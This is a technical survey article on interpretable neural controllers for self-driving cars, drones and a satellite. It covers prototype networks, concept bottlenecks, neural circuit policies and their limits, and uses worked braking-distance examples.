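# Explainable-by-design deep learning for safety-critical autonomy: interpretable architectures, visualisation and symbolic surrogate models

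## Learned controllers and what it means to explain one

A controller, or policy, is a function that maps what a vehicle or robot senses, or an estimate of its state, to an action such as a steering angle or a motor speed. Engineers traditionally write controllers as equations and rules. In a learned controller, the function is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights from data. A small network named ALVINN steered a car on public roads as early as 1989, and larger networks have since driven cars in traffic, flown racing drones and turned a satellite in orbit.

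Explainable-by-design deep learning aims to build neural networks whose decisions people can understand. It is part of explainable AI, which also includes methods for explaining a network after training. Explainability matters most where a wrong action can injure someone or destroy the vehicle. In those cases, someone has to judge beforehand whether the controller is safe enough, usually without being able to say why it chooses its actions.

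### How a network learns to control

In imitation learning, one of the two dominant training methods, the network learns to copy an expert. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known case, a steering network at NVIDIA. For about 72 hours of driving, cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while the car's data bus supplied the driver's steering angle. The network computed a steering command for each image, and training adjusted the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between that command and the driver's.

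Good drivers rarely drift out of lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of correcting a drift. The NVIDIA team therefore added images from two side cameras, along with artificially shifted and rotated views, and paired each with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

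The recovery images address a weakness of imitation in general. A controller works in closed loop, so each action changes what it senses next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show the consequence in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a network errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert met, its expected number of mistakes over T steps of its own driving can reach T²ε, because one error can lead into situations absent from the training data, where more errors follow. With ε at one in 10,000 and T at 100, independent errors would add up to 0.01 expected mistakes, while the worst case under compounding is 1. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. Where the expert can recover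 quickly from a slip, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then grows in proportion to T instead of T².

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a number called the reward after each one, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that the total reward rises. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a network this way to point a 4.2 kg satellite by speeding up and slowing down its reaction wheels. Their reward, computed once per simulated second, is a graded scale:

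- A pointing error below about 1° earns between 1 and 11 points, with the most for a satellite that has stopped rotating.
- Outside that range, a step that reduces the error earns up to 1 point.
- A step that increases the error loses roughly 1 point if the drift is slowing and between 1 and 2 if it is not.

Rotation and remaining error lead to further deductions throughout. The team also varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% per axis, so that the network would still work if the real satellite differed from the model. On 30 October 2025, the network turned the real satellite to within 1° of its target in 114 seconds. According to Djebko and colleagues, this was the first time an AI-based controller had done this in orbit.

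The reward defines what the engineers wanted the network to achieve, but not how, and the trained weights don't show which term of the reward produced which behaviour. Imitation learning has the same gap, since the NVIDIA recordings contained the driver's steering angles but not the reasons for them.

### Modular stacks and end-to-end models

How much this matters depends partly on how much of the task the network takes over. *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual modular stack in a self-driving car: perception detects obstacles and traffic lights and locates the car, prediction forecasts where other road users will go, planning computes a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Each module passes on quantities with a physical meaning, so if the car brakes late, an engineer can check whether perception missed the obstacle or planning failed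 to account for it.

A modular stack can still contain learned parts. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a racing drone in which one network picks out the gates in the camera image, conventional geometry and filtering estimate the drone's position and motion, and a second network converts that estimate directly into motor commands 500 times a second. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. The second network has only three layers of 64 neurons. Anyone can inspect the state estimate that enters it, but why it produces particular motor commands from a given estimate is as unclear as in a much larger model, although its small size makes some of the later remedies more practical.

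An end-to-end model is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control command. Its proponents argue that separately built modules work poorly together. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module may improve on detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the planning module may receive delayed or simplified information that has lost useful detail. Ten years earlier, Bojarski and colleagues similarly argued that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because they are easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best overall performance.

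The contrast has softened. According to Guan and colleagues, many current end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate stages, such as a map of occupied space or a list of tracked objects, and train them together to improve the final plan. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end models are displacing modular pipelines as the dominant commercial strategy for self-driving cars, starting with systems that a human driver supervises. Drone racing was slower to change, and *SkyDreamer* (2025) noted that the champion-level systems of the time were still modular.

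With end-to-end networks, the car industry gives up some ability to locate faults. In their systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) judged these networks much less interpretable than modular pipelines and harder to assure. But modular pipelines can pass a mistake from one module to the next, a problem that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls error propagation.

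### A braking rule, in code and in weights

Conventional safety engineering relies on tracing requirements through to code. Engineers write a requirement, derive a design from it, write code for the design and test the code. An assessor can follow any requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and any line back to the requirement that justifies it.

A small example, which will return in later sections, shows what goes missing. A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, in metres per second, with a gap of d metres. It must stop before it hits the obstacle. The system takes 0.5 s to react, during which the vehicle covers 0.5v metres. It then brakes at 6 m/s², which takes a further v²/(2 × 6), or v²/12, metres. So it must brake when d falls to

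0.5v + v²/12.

At 12 m/s (43 km/h) this is 6 + 12 = 18 m. At 24 m/s it is 12 + 48 = 60 m.

A programmer can write this rule as one line of code. An assessor can check the line against the physics and ask what happens if the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s². If a network learns the same task from recorded drivers, no single line contains the rule. The braking point depends on all the weights together, and the same weights also determine everything else the network does. The NVIDIA steering network had about 250,000 weights, and Bojarski and colleagues built it partly to avoid a collection of "if, then, else" rules. They meant the early layers to extract features from the image and the last three to act as the controller, but conceded that end-to-end training leaves no clean break between the two.

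The training data partly serve as the specification. To teach lane following, Bojarski and colleagues discarded every frame in which the driver was changing lanes or turning, and they over-represented curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. Both choices shaped how the car steers, but neither would appear in a review of the code. A programmer can fix a fault in conventional code by editing the faulty line and retesting whatever depends on it, whereas a team with a faulty network adds data and retrains, which may change the network's behaviour in situations where it had already passed tests.

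Average accuracy is a poor substitute for tracing. Suppose the vehicle travels at 12 m/s and the controller decides whether to brake ten times a second, or once every 1.2 m. Starting 102 m from the obstacle, it correctly does not brake at the first 70 readings. At the next reading the gap is 18 m and it should brake, but it waits for one more reading. The vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.8 m/s, even though the controller was right on 70 of 71 readings.

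For software, the strongest alternative to testing is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model or closed-loop system has a stated property for all inputs in a stated set. Zheng and colleagues argue that learned components undermine traditional formal verification. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, also offered little help. Kuznietsov and colleagues observed in 2024 that it was not written with data-driven AI in mind.

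### What counts as an explanation

A model is interpretable by design if people can read its own decision steps without a second model to explain them. The one-line braking rule is an example. However, Kuznietsov and colleagues note that a system made entirely of readable parts can still be too large for an outside auditor to follow from input to output, so a decision tree with a million branches may be readable only in principle.

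A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after the model is trained. A familiar example is the saliency map, an image that marks the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive, as estimated by the method.

Explanations of either kind can be local or global. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the car braked at a particular junction. A global explanation covers all of the model's behaviour, as the formula 0.5v + v²/12 does for the braking rule. Collecting many local explanations does not produce a global one, because the next input may be of a kind that none of them covered.

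Fidelity is how closely the outputs of a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is whether an explanation names what caused the network's output. Suppose that in every training recording the stationary obstacle was a broken-down car with its hazard lights flashing. The network has learned to brake when the lights look bright enough, which in those recordings happens at about the right distance. An engineer then fits the rule "brake when d falls to 0.5v + v²/12" and finds that it matches the network in 99 of 100 test scenes taken from the same recordings. The rule has 99% fidelity on that set, but it is unfaithful as an explanation because the network responds to the lights and does not use the gap. If the vehicle meets an unlit lorry, the rule's output is to brake, but the network does not brake. A saliency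 map that highlighted the lights would be faithful on this point, but it would give no way to calculate when the network will brake.

Some networks use attention weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of the input counts. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that these weights often yield explanations that are plausible, meaning intuitively right, but not faithful. People who believe such explanations may rely on the system too much or too little.

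### Who needs the explanation

The engineer looking for faults wants to know what to change. A faithful local explanation of a single failure can be enough, and it need not be simple, since the engineer has time and knows the system. In the hazard-light case, if the team learned that the lights triggered the braking, they would go and record unlit vehicles.

An assessor has to decide whether the evidence supports release. That evidence usually comes in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its safety claim covers every situation in the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. Even many convincing local explanations are weak evidence for a claim that broad. A global explanation is stronger evidence, provided that it is true of the network that will control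 the vehicle.

The operator must decide whether to intervene, often within seconds. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe cars in which the driver may do other things while the system drives but must be ready to take over if it fails or leaves its operational design domain. Such a driver needs to know when to distrust the car, and a full causal account would come too late to help. Sometimes no operator is available. The satellite that Djebko and colleagues flew was in radio contact for at most about 12 minutes per pass, and its later manoeuvres ran unattended. A program called the Safety Cage intervenes instead, switching the network off when a measurement crosses a preset limit, such as a rotation rate of 20° per second.

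The accident investigator works backwards from one event, and others may use the findings to assign liability. A plausible but unfaithful explanation does the most direct harm here, because it can lead people to blame the wrong component or party. Regulators' definitions of explainability give these audiences different weight.

### Four positions

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched the literature in September 2023, kept 84 publications and sorted the methods into five categories. In interpretable design, the model itself is readable. Interpretable surrogates approximate an opaque model, and interpretable monitors check its output while it runs. Auxiliary explanations, such as attention maps, are by-products of the network's computation. In interpretable validation, readable algorithms generate difficult behaviour by other road users to test the vehicle.

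As of that date, the review found no end-to-end model that was interpretable by design, and only three of the papers on interpretable design had tested their explanations on people.

The methods available now support four broad answers to the problem of the unreadable controller:

- Build the network so that people can read its own decision steps.
- Keep an ordinary trained network and make its internal workings visible.
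- Describe the network with rules, a decision tree or a formula extracted from its behaviour, or let these replace it.
- Leave the network unexplained and assure its behaviour by proof, monitoring and testing.

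## Networks that decide by prototypes and named concepts

The best-known argument for building readable models is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box is a model whose decision steps people cannot read. Rudin objects to using such a model to make decisions and fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box. Otherwise, its explanation is wrong for some inputs, and users usually can't tell which.

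The braking rule fitted to the hazard-light network, for example, misdescribes the network for every unlit lorry. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She also disputes the assumption that such models must be less accurate, especially where the inputs are already meaningful quantities.

Her argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "this network responds to hazard lights", can be true without describing everything the network does.

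Critics also object that an interpretable model may be less accurate. *Stop comparing spells*, a paper on medical statistics, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five variables with a clear physiological meaning and catches 75% of cases, while the other combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. Refusing the second model on principle could lead to avoidable deaths. The paper's first response is that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable alternative. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between the two models today.

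The other difficulty is that even simple models can mislead their readers, as *No silver bullet* explains. Suppose a decision tree tests whether it is raining and then whether the gap is below 18 m, and it brakes below 18 m in either weather. On a wet day, the path through the tree is "raining, gap below 18 m, brake", although the rain made no difference. The paper recommends finding the smallest set of reasons sufficient for the decision with an algorithm that runs quickly on decision trees.

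A decision tree works well on a table with columns such as speed and gap, but a vehicle's camera supplies a grid of pixel values, and no single pixel means anything by itself. Designers who want readable steps have mostly tried comparing the image with stored examples or converting it into named quantities.

### Classifying road scenes by stored images

A prototype is a stored example, or a learned pattern tied to one, that a model compares with new inputs. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), co-authored by Rudin, describes an early network that uses prototypes. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, and each prototype is another such list, close to the encoding of a training image. A decoder turns the prototypes into images that people can look at.

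Angelov and Soares (2020), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, did without the decoder by using real training images as prototypes. Lancaster University's *XAI* project page names Ford as the funder and gives the research question: can a model with a transparent structure perform as well as a deep network? Training xDNN takes five steps, and the last four treat each class of image separately:

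1. VGG-16, an image-recognition network trained beforehand on other pictures, converts each image into 4,096 numbers called features. xDNN rescales each feature to lie between 0 and 1.
2. xDNN computes each image's density, 1/(1 + ‖x − μ‖²/σ²). Here x is the image's list of features, μ is the average list for the class and σ² measures how widely the class is spread. An image exactly at the average has density 1, and one whose squared distance from it equals σ² has density 0.5.
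3. It combines the densities, giving more weight to prototypes that represent more images, and scales the result into a probability distribution called typicality. The peaks mark the most representative images.
4. Images arrive one at a time, and the first becomes a prototype. A later image becomes a new prototype if its density is at least as high as that of every existing prototype, or at least as low. Otherwise it joins the group around the nearest one.
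5. Neighbouring groups of the same class merge into larger ones, which Angelov and Soares call MegaClouds, to keep the final rule short.

To classify a new image, xDNN extracts its features in the same way and scores its similarity to each prototype with the density formula, using the prototype's features in place of the average. It then assigns the image to the class of the highest-scoring prototype. If the closest "night" prototype scores 0.8 and the closest "tunnel" prototype scores 0.6, xDNN classifies the image as "night". People can read the model as rules of the form "IF the image resembles this photograph OR this one, THEN it is a daylight scene", with the actual photographs shown in the rule.

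Angelov and Soares tested xDNN on iROADS, a set of 4,656 frames filmed from moving vehicles in seven conditions: daylight, night, rainy day, rainy night, snow, sun glare and tunnel. They used tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set for a model trained on the rest. xDNN labelled 99.59% of frames correctly, compared with 99.51% for VGG-16 used as an ordinary classifier. It used 27 MegaClouds, about four per class, while an earlier rule-based model from the same group used 521 prototypes and reached 99.02%.

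The difference from VGG-16 is about four frames, so the result is better read as a tie. Both models' scores may also be inflated, because consecutive frames from one drive can look almost identical, and Angelov and Soares do not say whether they kept near-duplicates of the test frames out of the training set. The task is also much easier than driving, since the model only identifies the conditions and its outputs do not affect what it sees next. Recognising snow or glare could still help a vehicle detect that it has left its operational design domain.

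The feature extractor stays opaque. A reader can see which photograph an image most resembled, but the resemblance is measured by how close two lists of 4,096 unnamed numbers are. Two daylight scenes might match because of the sky, the road surface or the camera's exposure, and the rule does not show which. The photograph is also only an approximate guide to the comparison, because the published update rule shifts a prototype's stored features each time another image joins its group but keeps the same photograph.

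xDNN is at least easier to repair than an ordinary network, because engineers can add a prototype without altering the existing ones. The new prototype will change the answer only for images that resemble it more than any other, and engineers can search for those images and check them.

### Prototypes in a controller

Controllers usually have no labelled correct actions to learn from. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) addresses this by starting from a controller already trained with reinforcement learning. Its Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) keeps most of that controller and replaces the last step.

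Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, set out the equations. The trained controller consists of an encoder, which turns the current state s into a list of numbers z, and a final layer, which computes the action as Wz + b from learned weights W and b. PW-Net discards the final layer. People choose one or more example states for each action, such as a view of a left-hand bend for "steer left", and the encoder converts these into prototypes. PW-Net then scores how close the current state is to each prototype p:

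similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where d is the distance between z and p, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is exact. The strength of each action is a weighted sum of these scores, and people set the weights by hand.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the current state lies at distance 0.1 from the "brake" prototype and 2 from the "accelerate" prototype. The scores are about 3.9 and 0.2. With equal weights, the network outputs "brake", and the state's closeness to the stored braking scene explains why. People choose the examples and set the weights. PW-Net's similarity scores produce the action, whereas methods such as *ProtoX* (2022) use prototypes to explain a trained agent after the fact.

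The choice of prototypes turned out to matter a great deal for performance. Vamshi and Yang compared several ways of choosing them in Car Racing, a simulated drive round a track:

| Source of the prototypes | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No prototypes (original black box) | 219.56 |
| Chosen by people | 220.72 |
| Chosen automatically by Vamshi and Yang's method | 220.91 |
| Centres of clusters of similar states | −1.56 |
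| Learned together with the controller's task | −10.23 |

The top three scores are effectively equal, especially since Vamshi and Yang reran the black box but took the score for human-chosen prototypes from the original PW-Net work. The other two methods failed completely. Learned prototypes did less badly in a simulated Moon landing, with a reward of 131 against 215 for the black box. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) also found that prototypes designed with human experience outperformed learned ones in an energy storage controller.

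People can choose prototypes only where they can recognise the situation. One of Vamshi and Yang's tests uses a simulated humanoid with 17 joint controls, and a person would struggle to pick the joint readings that best represent any one control. Their method therefore runs the trained controller, records the encoded states and labels each with the dominant action at that moment. A small network learns to group states with the same label and separate the others, while preserving the local shape of the data. For each action, the method then selects the recorded state nearest to the centre the network learned. This prototype is a situation the controller actually met, so it is easier to inspect than an average of many situations.

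Vamshi and Yang attribute the poor results of learned prototypes to training the prototypes and the task at the same time. *This State Looks Like That*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, suggests that joint training does not always lead to poor results. Its ProtoSAC model builds learned prototypes into the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it matched the standard version of that algorithm on continuous control tasks. Each prototype represents a cluster of states and has its own probability distribution over actions. The model blends these distributions according to how similar the current state is to each prototype.

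PW-Net inherits its encoder from the black box, so it shares xDNN's weakness. If the "brake" prototype shows a broken-down car with its hazard lights flashing, the encoder may match scenes to it mainly by the lights. The controller could then drive into an unlit lorry, even though the prototype's picture of a stopped car looks like a sensible explanation for braking.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck states in words what the controller has recognised. It is a layer of human-named quantities, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "gap in metres", through which all information must pass before the decision. Koh and colleagues set out the general design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* in 2020. For an input x, the model computes

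c = g(x), then y = f(c).

The function g, usually a deep network, estimates the concepts c from the image. The function f, which can be very simple, computes the output y from the concepts alone. Training requires examples in which people or a simulator have supplied both the correct concepts and the correct output. Developers can train the two functions in three ways:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the labelled concepts, and f separately learns to predict the output from the same labels. f never encounters g's mistakes during training, so it may respond badly to them on the road.
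- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the concept values that g actually produces. If g regularly overestimates gaps, f can learn to compensate.
- In joint training, both learn at once. The algorithm reduces the error in the output plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ is a number that the developers choose. A large λ keeps the concepts close to their labels. With λ at zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network whose middle layer has no fixed meaning.

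Joint training gives the algorithm the most freedom to improve the output, but it can make concept leakage more likely, in which a value labelled "pedestrian ahead" carries other information that f uses.

Since f receives only c, a person can correct a concept while the model is running, and f will use the corrected value. Prototypes offer no comparable way to intervene, because a person who disagrees with a similarity score has no obvious correct score to replace it with. However, Vamshi and Yang point out that concept models usually need a vocabulary fixed in advance or data with concept labels, and that they do not tie their explanations to concrete examples.

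### Correcting "pedestrian ahead"

A car might use three concepts: its speed v, the gap d to the nearest object in its path, and the probability p that this object is a pedestrian. For simplicity, f contains only one rule. The car brakes if p is at least 0.5 and d is no more than the stopping distance, 0.5v + v²/12. Otherwise it keeps its speed.

In a recorded drive, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The car is travelling at 12 m/s, so its stopping distance is 18 m. From the image, g estimates a gap of 18 m but puts the probability of a pedestrian at only 0.2, perhaps because the van hides half the person. The distance condition holds but the pedestrian condition fails, so the car keeps its speed.

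An engineer replays the scene and changes only p, from 0.2 to 1. Both conditions now hold, so f outputs a brake command, which would have stopped the car just in time. The engineer now knows that the error was in g, not f, and that the team needs more training images of half-hidden pedestrians. Engineers can trace faults in modular stacks in the same way.

The correction would have failed if g had missed the pedestrian altogether and measured the gap to a parked car 30 m away. Setting p to 1 would then leave the action unchanged, because 30 m is more than the stopping distance. The engineer would also have to correct the gap, because f takes the two concepts as separate inputs, even though on a real road the gap is 18 m because the pedestrian is there.

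Correcting a concept live is harder than correcting it in a replay. If a person took 1.5 seconds to notice the error and change the value, the car would cover the whole 18 m in that time. Live correction makes more sense for slower decisions, such as telling a waiting car that the lane ahead is closed.

### From distances and angles to concept-based planners

The idea of predicting readable quantities before acting is older than the term "concept bottleneck". In *DeepDriving* (2015), Chen and colleagues at Princeton University trained a network on images from a driving game to estimate a short list of quantities, including the car's angle to the road and its distances to the lane markings and to the cars ahead. A simple hand-written controller turned these into steering and speed commands. In the notation above, the network was g and the controller was f, an ordinary program that an assessor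 could read line by line. It could have included the one-line braking rule.

However, a readable f does not protect against a wrong g. Suppose g overestimates every gap by 10%. At 12 m/s, the rule brakes when the estimated gap is 18 m, but the true gap is then 16.4 m. After the half-second reaction time, only 10.4 m remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.4 m/s. Although every line of f is correct, the system's safety still depends on how accurate g is across the whole operational design domain.

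Estimated distances suit lane-keeping, but modern planners handle far more varied situations. For such planners, researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional, again led by Eoin Kenny, built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), published in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they inserted a concept classifier into the middle of an existing learned planner. The classifier translates the planner's internal signals into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the final part of the planner must choose a path using those concepts. The car displays the concepts as it drives.

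The team trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, which shows how much labelling a rich vocabulary of concepts can require. They also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding the concepts would not make the car drive worse.

On a private test track, a Motional robotaxi stopped each time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner had detected the cyclist. The displayed concepts showed that it had not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close. A driver who knows this can slow down or take over earlier, and an engineer knows which component to repair.

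The developers call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the final part of the planner acts on the displayed concepts. This is strictly true only if that part receives no other information about the scene and each concept matches its label. If the planner reacts to something outside its set of concepts, such as a reflection on a wet road, the display cannot name it. According to MIT News, a possible next step is to cover more concepts. Motional hopes the approach will also help with drones and surgical robots, but the published road tests involved only a car.

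### Shared features and causal links

Some recent methods try to avoid both the effort of labelling concepts and the vagueness of similarity scores. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) criticise prototype networks because people often cannot predict which images the network will rate as similar. Their image classifier describes every class by the same small number of general features, and classes can share features. In one version for recognising birds, each species gets three of 30 features. Two cowbird species share two features and differ only in the third, which detects a red eye.

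To build the model, Norrenbrock and colleagues first train an ordinary network. An optimisation procedure then selects a few of its features and assigns them to classes. Each feature counts either fully towards a class or not at all, so a class's score is the sum of its few features. The procedure also forces many pairs of similar classes to differ in exactly one feature. Finally, the team retrains the network so that the selected features fit their new roles. The model keeps about 99% of the accuracy of comparable black boxes.

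CHiQPM can also give a less specific answer. If the bird's eye is not clearly visible, the model returns a group of similar black birds instead of guessing one species. Developers set how broad these groups are using conformal prediction. They choose an acceptable error rate, say 5%, and use a separate set of labelled images to find how broad the groups must be to contain the right answer at least 95% of the time. A driving system built this way might report "pedestrian or cyclist" and brake for either.

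The 95% is an average, and it applies only to new images from the same mix of situations as the labelled set. A car that drives from a dry city into snow breaks that condition. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested CHiQPM on image-recognition benchmarks, so its value for driving is still a conjecture. Its features also have no names, so people have to work out from highlighted regions what each one detects, such as red eyes, and they may get it wrong.

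None of these designs solves the problem of the missed pedestrian, where correcting one concept left a related concept wrong. *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (D'Elia, 2025) defines causal reliability as a model's ability to follow the real causes behind its data instead of relying on correlations. Most concept models fall short of this because they learn which concepts tend to occur together, not which ones cause others. The paper gives the example of a freight terminal where trains leave late whenever truck traffic is heavy. The trucks may be causing the delays, or slow cranes may be holding up both. A model that has learned only the correlation cannot show an operator whether another crane would help.

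D'Elia's doctoral proposal describes a method that would first learn the concepts, then a graph of which concept influences which, and finally equations for how they change over time. In a car, such a graph could link "pedestrian ahead" to the gap, so that correcting one would make the model revise the other. The equations are meant to improve how concept models handle change over time, which D'Elia considers underdeveloped. A bottleneck that starts afresh with every frame, for example, loses track of a pedestrian who walks behind a van. The proposal dates from May 2025 and contains no experimental results. D'Elia plans to test the method on automated freight terminals, where decisions allow more time than in a moving car.

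## Networks with few control neurons or an explicit planning stage

Prototypes and concept bottlenecks add readable components to a large network. Neural circuit policies instead make the decision-making part small enough for an engineer to inspect every neuron. Other designs keep a large network but have it produce recognisable intermediate results that can be displayed on a screen, such as the detected positions of other vehicles and their predicted paths.

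### A neuron that adjusts its own speed

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) steered a car with 19 control neurons. The neurons convert 32 features of the camera image into a steering command through 253 connections.

An ordinary artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. Lechner and colleagues used a more elaborate one, the liquid time-constant neuron, based on models of the nervous systems of small animals. Its state x changes over time, like the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, the doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the step-by-step rule for computing x. Written as a differential equation, the rule is

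C dx/dt = g(x_leak − x) + Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ(Eⱼ − x), with sⱼ = σ(γⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)).

- C is the capacitance. The larger it is, the more slowly x changes.
- x_leak is the resting value, and g sets how strongly x returns to it.
- xⱼ is the state of neuron j, which sends a signal to this one. The S-shaped function σ converts it into an activation sⱼ between 0 and 1.
- μⱼ is the value of xⱼ at which the activation reaches one half, and γⱼ sets how steeply it rises there.
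- wⱼ is the strength of the synapse, and Eⱼ is the value towards which the synapse pulls x. Some synapses pull the state up and others pull it down.

The inputs also affect how fast the neuron reacts. Its time constant, the time x takes to cover about 63% of the distance to a new target, is C/(g + Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ). Suppose C and g are both 1, the resting value is 0, and a single synapse has strength 4 and pulls x towards 1. While the sending neuron is silent, x stays at 0 and the time constant is 1. When the sending neuron is fully active, x moves towards 4/5, or 0.8, and the time constant falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the neuron reacts five times as fast. The time constant is called liquid because it changes with the inputs.

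The car's computer solves the equation approximately, in six small steps per camera frame. Researchers later found an approximate closed-form solution that doesn't need these steps, and reported that it made training and operation 10 to 100,000 times faster.

### Wiring the controller

Ahead of the control neurons are five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns and reduce it to the 32 features. Each feature goes to one sensory neuron. The 19 control neurons are 12 interneurons, six command neurons and one motor neuron. This order follows the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but an algorithm chooses the individual connections:

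1. It connects each sensory neuron to a set number of randomly chosen interneurons, and gives each synapse a random sign. An interneuron left without any input receives the average number of synapses.
2. It connects the interneurons to the command neurons in the same way.
3. It adds random connections among the command neurons, so that earlier states can influence later ones.
4. It connects the motor neuron to some of the command neurons.

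The motor neuron outputs the curvature of the path the car should follow, and a formula converts this into a steering angle. Lechner and colleagues trained the convolutional layers and the control neurons together to imitate a human driver.

Hasani wanted the controller to have a short memory. A driver following a lane doesn't need to recall the road from more than a few seconds ago, and a network with a long memory may learn accidental patterns in its recordings. The main comparisons were with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard network with a longer memory; a CT-RNN, a simpler continuous-time network; and a CNN with no memory, adapted from NVIDIA's steering network. All but the CNN used the same convolutional layer design, with 79,420 weights.

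| Network | Control neurons | Synapses | Trainable values in the control part | Squared error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy | 19 | 253 | 1,065 | 3.22 |
| CT-RNN | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 | 3.43 |
| LSTM | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 | 3.17 |
| CNN | 1,100 | not given | 5,068,900, including convolutional layers | 4.28 |

The errors come from ten-fold cross-validation on public-road recordings from around Boston. A randomly wired version of the small network had an error of 5.19 and a fully connected one 5.18, which suggests that the four-layer pattern helps. However, the standard deviations across the ten test sets were about 4 to 5, so the ranking is uncertain.

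### Laps with a noisy camera

For the road test, each network steered a Toyota Prius round a private track at a constant 4.47 m/s (16 km/h). It drove five laps with clean camera images and two at each of three noise levels. The noise consisted of random values added to the pixels, with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At the highest level, the typical disturbance was more than half of that scale. Whenever the car left the road, the team steered it back and counted a crash.

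According to Hasani, the neural circuit policy was significantly better than the other networks at staying on the road as noise increased. In two incidents at the highest noise level, the LSTM and the CNN left the road where the neural circuit policy and the CT-RNN did not. The LSTM had the lowest error on recorded drives, so that error poorly predicted how well a network would steer with a disturbed camera.

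Two laps per noise level is a small sample. The test also shows little about unfamiliar roads, because the networks had trained on about 94 minutes of driving on the same track. Nor does it isolate the effect of the small controller. In Hasani's training settings, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, was 20 times lower for the neural circuit policy's convolutional layers than for the other networks. Those layers may have learned different features for that reason alone.

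### Reading single neurons

To see what individual neurons do, Hasani plotted their activity along the track. The motor neuron's activity differed between bends and straight stretches. One interneuron became active in left turns, where a change in its time constant made it react faster, while the motor neuron responded more smoothly in turns.

Hasani also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of neurons that accounts for the most variation in their activity. This combination accounted for 92% of the variation in the neural circuit policy, compared with 83% in the CNN, 60% in the CT-RNN and 51% in the LSTM. In the neural circuit policy, it separated bends from straight driving, and a second combination captured finer corrections. An engineer could therefore follow most of the controller's activity on one or two graphs.

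In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani went further and claimed that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The plots don't establish this, because a neuron that is active in left turns may cause the turn or only reflect a decision made elsewhere in the network. An engineer could test this by silencing the neuron and checking whether the car still turns. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), which also studies compact controllers, warns that a single behaviour may be spread across many neurons.

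The convolutional layers are a bigger obstacle to interpretation because they contain about 99% of the system's trainable parameters, and their 32 outputs are unnamed numbers, like the features in xDNN. Hasani used saliency maps to find out what the layers responded to. The maps highlighted the horizon for the neural circuit policy and the roadside for the CNN. The explanation of the controller's inputs is therefore post hoc, even though the controller itself is small enough to inspect.

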